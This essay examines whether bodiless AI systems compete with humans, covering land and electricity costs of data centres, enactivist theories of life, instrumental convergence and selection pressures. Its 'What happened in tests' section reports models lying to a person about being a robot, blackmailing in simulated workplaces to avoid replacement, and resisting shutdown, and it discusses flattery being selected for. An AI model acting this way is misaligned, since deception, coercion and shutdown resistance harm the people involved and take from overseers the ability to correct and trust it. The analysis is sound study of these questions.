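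The marsupial comparison is open to the same doubt as the squirrel case, because one group's decline after another arrives doesn't prove that competition caused it. But the economic argument doesn't depend on that comparison. Suppose a field produces $1,000 worth of wheat a year, but would produce $10,000 worth of electricity for data centres if it were covered with solar panels. The owner has a good reason to choose the panels. If enough owners do so, food becomes scarce, even if the robots don't eat wheat and aren't hostile to people. A household that used to spend $10,000 of its $30,000 income on food might then need $40,000 for the same meals.

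Something similar happened in the Highland Clearances of the 18th and 19th centuries, when Scottish landlords evicted many tenant farmers because sheep brought in more money. The sheep displaced the tenants even though they ate grass, which the tenants didn't, and weren't hostile to them.

Having a job might not protect people from this. In Restrepo's model, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace her. Suppose energy and land are the only scarce resources left. A person who lives entirely on wages could then not afford to survive if a machine could do her job with less energy and land than she needs.

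Moravec took this idea further in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He imagined a future in which minds live inside a vast computer network and pay for memory and computing time with what they produce. A person whose mind had moved into the network would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, and he supposed that these would take up a thousand times as much memory as the mind itself. He compared such a person to someone in a heavy diving suit "among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". This is extremely speculative, but it reverses the argument from embodiment, since humans in this future do compete with AI and lose because they need a body.

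The pricing argument is weak because it barely accounts for who owns things. The owner of the field gets richer when the price of land rises, and so does anyone with shares in the robotic industries. Rising prices squeeze out people who have to buy or rent what they need and have little to sell except their labour. If everyone owned some land or a share of the machines, high prices would also bring them high incomes. Moravec's conclusion therefore holds only if most people own very little or lose what they own.

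Moravec thought governments could delay the outcome. They could tax the robots' output and use the money to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time. He also thought people would have to pass laws to keep the robot industries cooperative. But he believed robots would eventually succeed us anyway.

### Grass above the treeline

Bardi is more optimistic. He accepts that humans and AI are now competing for land, and warns that people risk being "paneled out" as solar panels spread over farmland. But a weaker competitor can survive where the stronger one can't. Trees usually beat grass by shading it. High on a mountain, however, cold makes it harder for trees to move nutrients between their roots and leaves, so no trees grow there and the grass gets the sunlight.

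Bardi expects a similar boundary between humans and AI. Solar panels work best on flat, sunny, dry land, mainly in deserts, where few people have ever lived. They work worse in rainforests, monsoon regions and places far from the equator. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the planet's ice-free land is bad for solar panels but decent for people. Since sunlight is much stronger in space, he thinks AI systems would put most of their panels there and largely leave that land to us. He acknowledges that computers in space would have to get rid of waste heat and withstand radiation, but he thinks engineers can solve both problems.

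Bardi expects that people and machines together would use up the easily mined minerals. A smaller human population would then recycle the ruins of our cities and might have to go back to farming.

The main problem with the analogy is that trees can't live above the treeline, whereas solar panels still produce electricity under clouds. Bardi admits this. The boundary between humans and machines would therefore depend on cost, and could move if AI systems needed more energy or panels got cheaper. That would make it much less reliable protection for humans than the treeline is for grass. Even if the machines stayed off our land, collectors in space could block sunlight on its way to Earth, as in Yudkowsky's example.

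Competitors can also coexist without separating. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, found that closely related plants with extremely similar needs often live together in the Arctic, because the severe conditions matter more than competition does. Presumably the cold keeps the plants too sparse to crowd each other out. A shortage of chips or a legal limit on data centres could likewise keep the number of machines low enough for them to share the same regions with people.

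### Electricity, water and land today

Data centres already use some of the resources that people use. Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions* cites estimates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that American data centres used 58 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2014 and 176 in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's total. The laboratory now expects that share to reach about 11.8% by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?*. These figures include electricity used for purposes other than AI, such as streaming films and storing photographs. A Harvard-led study of 403 of the largest data centres could not determine how much of their electricity went to AI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates*.

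A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a power company spends $100 million a year on its lines and equipment and sells a million megawatt-hours. Each megawatt-hour has to bring in $100 to cover this cost. If a data centre buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours and the existing equipment can supply it, the cost per megawatt-hour falls to $80. If the company instead has to spend an extra $50 million a year on new equipment and spreads that over all its customers, the cost per megawatt-hour rises to $120.

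This may explain why studies of electricity bills seem to disagree. Fortune (2026) reports that a working paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, using data from 2015 to 2024, found that data centres had lowered retail electricity costs. Another working paper, by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 42 power companies between 2020 and 2025. According to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, it attributed about 4% of the rise in household prices to new data centres, or $1.70 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. For industrial customers, the figure was 15%. A Columbia University review, described in T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*, concluded that data centres are not the main reason for rising household prices, and gave more weight to ageing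 equipment, severe weather and fuel costs. Google's charitable arm supported the review, so it should be read carefully, but independent estimates of the average effect are also small.

The effect is much larger where electricity is scarce. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Hammer reports in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* that this price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 the following year, and has since stayed above $320. PJM's independent market monitor estimates that four auctions cost $29.4 billion more than they would have without data centres. That is about $110 a year for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. About $12.8 billion of the total is for periods that begin in mid-2027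 or later.

Electricity shortages can also end. Boston 25 News' *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US* reports that the equivalent price on a neighbouring Midwestern grid fell by more than 40% in a year after new supply arrived, mainly from solar power. Competition for electricity therefore depends largely on whether companies can build power plants as fast as they build data centres. PJM's latest auction still fell well short of the supply it needed.

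Water and land are harder to increase. Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water, which they may take from the same source as a nearby town. Other cooling methods use less water but often more electricity. Rockefeller Institute (2026) lists water use, noise and strain on the grid among the common objections to data centres, while supporters point to jobs and tax revenue. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, recalls in Inside Climate News' *‘It’s Not Too Late’* that when his team began studying AI's resource use, nobody was discussing how its growth would fit with plans for water and power.

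The needs of people and machines differ less than it first appears. Besides food, water and air, people now use electricity to heat, cook and refrigerate, and growing food takes land, water and energy.

### Who is competing with whom

Companies that own or rent data centres compete with other groups of people for power, and today's AI systems don't bid for it themselves. You's team examined who paid for new power lines and equipment on four large American grids in 2025. Kantra, in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, reports that data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of the cost but paid only $3.12 billion, and other customers paid the rest. One reason is that power companies often divide costs according to past electricity use, which is zero for data centres that haven't been built yet.

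The people who pay more for electricity because of AI aren't always the ones who benefit from it. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that some of the states with the largest cost increases, such as West Virginia and Ohio, also use generative AI the least. Someone in West Virginia may be helping to pay for a model she never uses, owned by people in California. But the same person can both pay and benefit. A retired teacher's electricity bill may rise while her pension fund earns money from shares in the company that caused the increase.

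People have won some of these contests. Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026) reports that a record number of data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, amid local opposition over costs, noise, land and water. In March, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary pledge to pay for the new power supply their data centres need. According to Texas Public Radio's *AI data centers* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a bill in September that would have states consider making large customers pay the costs they cause. Its opponents in the Senate want a stricter version. The public often can't judge such arrangements because many contracts are secret. One study found that officials had signed confidentiality agreements in 80% of the places in Virginia with existing or planned data centres.

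These are modest examples of the government intervention that Moravec had in mind. Some of the remedies would cost the companies little. Kantra reports the Cornell team's finding that data centres could reduce the need for expensive grid upgrades by cutting their electricity use during 22 hours of peak demand a year. Because software can run in many places, a company could move some of its computing to another region during those hours, or it could delay the work. A family in the same region would still need to heat its home during the peak.

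## Does a system without a living body have anything to compete for?

When a data centre switches off some of its computers during an hour of peak demand, the programs on them don't suffer. A family that goes without heating on a winter evening does. A defender of the argument from embodiment can use this difference to claim that AI systems have no cause to compete with anyone. The reasoning, which we can call the argument from life, has five steps:

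1. A living thing has to keep feeding and rebuilding itself, or it ceases to exist.
2. Some things are therefore good for it and others are bad for it.
3. A computer program has no such need.
4. Nothing is therefore good or bad for the program.
5. A system for which nothing is good or bad has no cause to compete.

The philosophers and biologists who developed the first steps wanted to explain life and mind, not to predict who competes with whom, so step 5 needs a separate argument even if they are right about everything else.

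### Keeping oneself going

In his 1966 book *The Phenomenon of Life*, the philosopher Hans Jonas observed that an organism survives only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. A stone can last for centuries without doing anything, but a mouse that stops eating and breathing soon dies. Jonas thought that even the simplest organism is therefore concerned with its own existence.

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. They described a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts. At first they denied that this gave organisms any real purpose, but Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) start from Immanuel Kant's view that people can't make sense of an organism without the idea of purpose, but also can't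 know whether the purpose is really there. They argue that modern biology lets us go further and say that an organism's purposes are its own, not just our way of describing it, because it continually establishes and preserves its own identity.

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) turn this idea into a test in *The Enactive Approach*. A scientist interferes with processes one at a time. Whenever stopping one process also stops another, she draws an arrow from the first to the second. In a living cell, some of the arrows form a loop. The membrane holds chemicals together so that they can react, and the reactions produce material that repairs the membrane. The loop can still depend on things outside it, as plants depend on the Sun.

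The processes must also be precarious, meaning that each would stop without the support of the others. A cell's parts are always decaying, and only the activity of the other parts keeps the cell going. Di Paolo and Thompson call a system autonomous if it meets both conditions.

An autonomous system may also be able to detect whether its situation is getting better or worse and adjust to it. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) called this ability adaptivity. Some species of bacteria, for example, are not attracted to a chemical they can't digest, even if it triggers the same sensors as food. They seem to respond to whether the chemical feeds them, although biologists long assumed that bacteria swim towards certain chemicals whether or not they are hungry.

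A language model fails this test. Its weights remain in storage when nobody is running it, and nothing the model does keeps them there. A simulated cell would also fail, because on this view a simulation of an autonomous system isn't itself autonomous.

However, Di Paolo and Thompson allow that a body might not consist only of biochemical processes. A company that sells access to a language model has a loop resembling the one in the cell. Subscriptions pay for electricity, the electricity keeps the model running, and the running model attracts subscriptions. If one stopped, the others would soon stop too, although people with living bodies do much of the work that maintains the loop. If the company counts as autonomous, a bodiless system could be part of something that has a stake in competition, even if the system has none of its own.

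### Does self-maintenance create purposes?

A thing can fall apart without having anything to lose, as Beaulieu and Kriegman's whirlpools and soufflés can. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) study precariousness in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that a computer turns on and off according to fixed rules. They use a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, to illustrate three types of fragility. A glider can break up when it hits another pattern, but few people would say the collision was bad for the glider.

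García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects that the features these theories use to explain purpose in organisms also occur in non-living processes. His example is autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the same reaction. If he is right, either some chemical reactions have purposes or organisms get theirs from something else. Thompson (2011) had already accepted part of this criticism. Because chemists can build simple systems that produce themselves, he considers self-production necessary but not sufficient for life. Adaptivity is supposed to help supply what is missing.

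In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward think the original theory of autopoiesis is consistent, but see a tension in the enactive view that living things are directed at their environment. They also criticise how enactivists use Jonas. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* replies that enactivism tries to justify its claims about purpose scientifically, though its critics doubt that the attempt succeeds.

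Another criticism is more relevant to AI. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, points out that Jonas leaves out reproduction. Many Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die, which is hard to explain if organisms seek only their own continued existence. Salmon do it because evolution favours whatever gets passed on, even when it kills the individual. So a living thing's behaviour can come from something other than the need to maintain itself, and the behaviour of software might too.

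These objections don't show that a program has anything to lose. Steps 3 and 4 seem right about present AI systems, provided that "good for it" is used in the enactivist sense.

### Feelings and the nervous system

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio emphasises feeling. A body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, and we sense how well it is doing so through feelings such as hunger and pain. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little emotion and made disastrous decisions about work and money. Damasio explained this by arguing that bodily feelings normally mark some options as good or bad before we have thought them through.

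If he is right, people need feelings to make sensible decisions. Elliot's case is weaker evidence about machines, because a chess program has no feelings either, yet it ranks its options better than any grandmaster. Ma and Narayanan go further and say an algorithm that cares about nothing could still be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He thinks conscious experience grows out of the brain's most basic job, which is regulating the body, so a computer that only processes information is unlikely to be conscious. If he is right, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go without being able to enjoy winning.

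In *The Human Biological Advantage Over AI*, William Stewart argues that the difference between humans and AI lies in the central nervous system. He says we understand what our actions do to others because we can feel pain and love, whereas AI systems have "no skin in the game". He thinks a nervous system can only be grown, not manufactured. He quotes an estimate that it would take about 2,000 years to fully analyse how the proteins on one side of a single synapse, a junction between nerve cells, might interact.

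This is a good reason to doubt that engineers will soon copy a human nervous system exactly, but it doesn't rule out a simpler system that could do the same job. A mechanical heart valve, for example, works without copying every protein in the original.

Stewart argues that humans are uniquely qualified to lead, because an ethical system without feeling behind it would be unreliable. He does not present this advantage as protection from competition, and even accepts that a system might take "active and desperate measures" to avoid being switched off. He compares systems without feeling to psychopaths, who can be especially dangerous because they imitate empathy without feeling it. If the comparison is fair, we should worry more about a rival that lacks feeling.

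### Competing without a stake

Trees compete for light without feeling anything, which is enough to refute the version of step 5 that relies on feeling. But trees are alive, so an enactivist can say that light is good for them. Rivers are a better counterexample to the version that relies on life. They aren't alive, but one river can erode its way back through a ridge until it reaches a second and diverts the second river's water, leaving less for the second river.

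A farmer on the second river would lose his water even though neither river has a reason to take it. A defender could reply that competition requires such a reason, and we can use the word that way. But people who ask whether AI will compete with them usually want to know what they might lose.

Lawrence concludes that people should fear intelligence that is not sentient, meaning it has no awareness or feelings. His concern is what he calls System Zero, the mass of algorithms that choose our advertisements and news, rather than machines that fight us for energy. Each algorithm has a simple task, such as predicting whether someone will click on a link. By testing what works on millions of people, the algorithms learn to keep us reading, often by showing us news that confirms our prejudices. They do this without wanting anything, and without anyone having planned it.

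In the terms used here, this is competition for control, since a person and an algorithm may both influence what the person reads next. Lawrence thinks System Zero gives us what we want at the moment rather than what we aspire to. His 2017 description of algorithms that react without considering context doesn't fit the AI agents of 2026 very well, but these more capable systems don't need to be sentient to influence people either. Lawrence proposes giving machines some self-awareness so that they can explain their decisions to us.

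### Goals that help with almost any other goal

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop tells an AI agent to have her catalogue ready by Friday. The agent can't finish if somebody switches it off on Thursday, and it might finish sooner with more computing power. It therefore has a reason to stay on and to get more computing power, although neither is good for it in the enactive sense. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve another goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that many different AI systems would have such goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea in *Superintelligence*.

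Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this in 2021. A simplified case shows the main idea. An agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among n other outcomes. If we give every outcome a random value in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best one, so

chance that staying on is best = n / (n + 1)

Staying on is best for 75% of possible goals if it gives the agent three outcomes to choose from, and for 99% if it gives the agent 99. The actual theorem is more general and shows that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, keeping a range of options open is optimal for most goals.

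The theorem is about the set of all possible goals, but developers don't pick an agent's goal at random. A company could try to train its agent to stop whenever its owner says so, and we can't tell from the theorem how likely the company is to succeed. The theorem also assumes that agents always choose the best action, which no real system does.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also examined agents with random desires. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their own desires and keep more choices open, but he found no similar tendency towards the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, which include gathering resources. He concluded that Bostrom's argument gives at best weak support to the claim that very intelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

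Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that two agents can conflict even when their goals are compatible. If one wants everything to be red and the other wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but the agents might still fight over the energy needed to make them. But this assumes that the agents take every effective opportunity to advance their goals. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as which way to move when it is in the hallway. It would keep the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so or trying to acquire a power station.

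Gathering resources also takes time and effort. A system that cares only about winning its current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources for future games. Grace adds that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that the idea is laughable. It might be easier for an AI system, though nobody knows how much easier.

Her objections are quite convincing as a reply to people who think an AI takeover is almost certain, but they do less to rule out ordinary competition. An agent that would never try to take over the world might still bid for computing time that someone else needs, or keep working when its owner would prefer it to stop.

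### What happened in tests

In 2023, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 needed a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website. When the person asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was not and that it had poor eyesight. In 2025, models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's simulated workplaces when they had no other way to reach their goal or avoid replacement. The same year, the research group Palisade found that some models interfered with an attempt to shut them down so that they could finish their work.

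These results show that models can pursue a goal by means nobody asked for and some people would have forbidden, but not that the models have needs of their own. The assigned task is often enough to explain the behaviour, since a model can't complete it after a shutdown. The training data also includes many stories in which machines refuse to be turned off, and the models may be following that familiar plot.

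The wording of the instructions also affects whether models resist shutdown. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's experiment with a clear instruction that shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested stopped resisting. A hungry animal still needs food whatever it is told. Resistance would be better evidence of a lasting goal if it persisted across many kinds of instructions, with no task left to finish. Even that would not establish a need in the enactive sense, because a shutdown doesn't damage the stored weights.

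The difference matters less to the people affected. An executive blackmailed by an AI agent would have the same problem whether the agent wanted to survive or was only trying to finish a report.

### Selection

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection could shape AI systems as it shapes organisms. Selection needs only that members of a population differ, that they pass on their features, and that some features help them spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions because, as Bardi noted, companies copy and modify the models that work well. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that gain power and influence, including by deceiving people.

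Suppose two versions of a shopping assistant start with 1,000 customers each and attract no new ones. One keeps 90% of its customers each month, and the other keeps 95% because it flatters them a little more. After two years, the first has about 80 customers and the second about 292. The company will probably base its next assistant on the second version, even if nobody noticed the flattery. That assistant would then behave as if it wanted to keep customers, although it wants nothing.

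The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development is more like the breeding of farm animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders look ahead and choose the traits they like, often including docility. Companies can likewise choose obedient systems, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they escaped human control and began to reproduce by themselves. Grace gives a related reason to expect obedience: employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

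This reply addresses concerns about control better than concerns about competition for resources. Cattle are docile, but like wheat they take up an enormous amount of land because people find them useful. Companies might similarly make the most copies of the most obedient AI systems, and every copy would need electricity. Breeders can also select only for traits they notice, and people can easily mistake an AI system's flattery for good service.

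### Competing on someone else's behalf

An AI system can compete without instrumental goals or selection if somebody tells it to. Suppose two furniture shops each use an agent to bid for the top advertising space on a website, which only one shop can have. The winning shop's owner benefits, but the agent gains nothing itself.

In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) argues that an AI expresses only the intentions and priorities of its programmers unless it is truly autonomous, as a living thing is. On this view, a language model that takes a client from a freelance translator carries out the aims of the company that sells it and of the client who wants a cheaper translation. Because the company and the client have things to gain and lose, it makes no difference to the translator that the model does not.

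Grace notes that corporations pursue goals and seek power, and that their goals clearly differ from everyone else's, yet people mostly keep the resulting problems under control. She uses this to question whether AI must lead to disaster, but the example also shows that something without a nervous system can compete. Someone who thinks competition requires a living body could answer that a corporation consists of living people, who have something at stake. That is true, but living people also give AI agents their instructions.

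Having no stake can even make the system a more effective competitor. A human debt collector may pity a family or tire of making calls, while a program will keep calling unless somebody has designed it to stop.

Delegation affects who wins. Grace expects the money that AI systems earn to go mostly to their owners, which would make it harder for the systems to build up power of their own. The translator would then be losing to other people, and in principle voters could tax those people or regulate what they do with AI. A system that kept competing after its owner told it to stop would be harder to deal with.

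### Robots with something to lose

Engineers might also try to give machines what they lack according to the argument from life. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that regulate their own bodily condition. The robots would have soft bodies full of sensors that could detect touch and damage, and they would act to keep themselves within safe limits. Man and Damasio wanted to make robots vulnerable, whereas most engineers try to make them hard to damage. They hoped that such a robot might develop something like feelings, and eventually some concern for the feelings of others.

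If the argument from life is right, a robot of this kind would have the stakes that other machines lack. If the furniture shop had one charging point and two deliveries to make, an ordinary robot would go out whenever the owner sent it, but a robot that really had to look after itself might have a reason to stay and charge when she wanted the sofa delivered. The closer engineers came to building an artificial living thing, the less safe it would be to assume that it had no reason to compete.

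However, a robot could regulate its temperature and protect its skin without being autonomous in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense. A rubber skin can last for years with the power off, so it doesn't depend on the robot's other processes the way a cell membrane depends on the cell's. Bruiger goes further and says that no robot is an organism, because real embodiment comes from a long history of evolution, which may be impossible to duplicate. But he also thinks that a truly autonomous machine, if one ever existed, would have its own needs and values. Its makers could influence these only in limited ways, as parents influence their children. He therefore sees a basic trade-off between a machine's autonomy and our control over it.

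This is a strong reason not to build such robots, especially since a delivery robot doesn't need feelings to do its job. But stakes might also make a robot easier to deal with. People settle many conflicts with promises, fines and threats, which work because the other side has something to gain or lose. A robot that needed the charging point might accept a later turn in return for a longer one.
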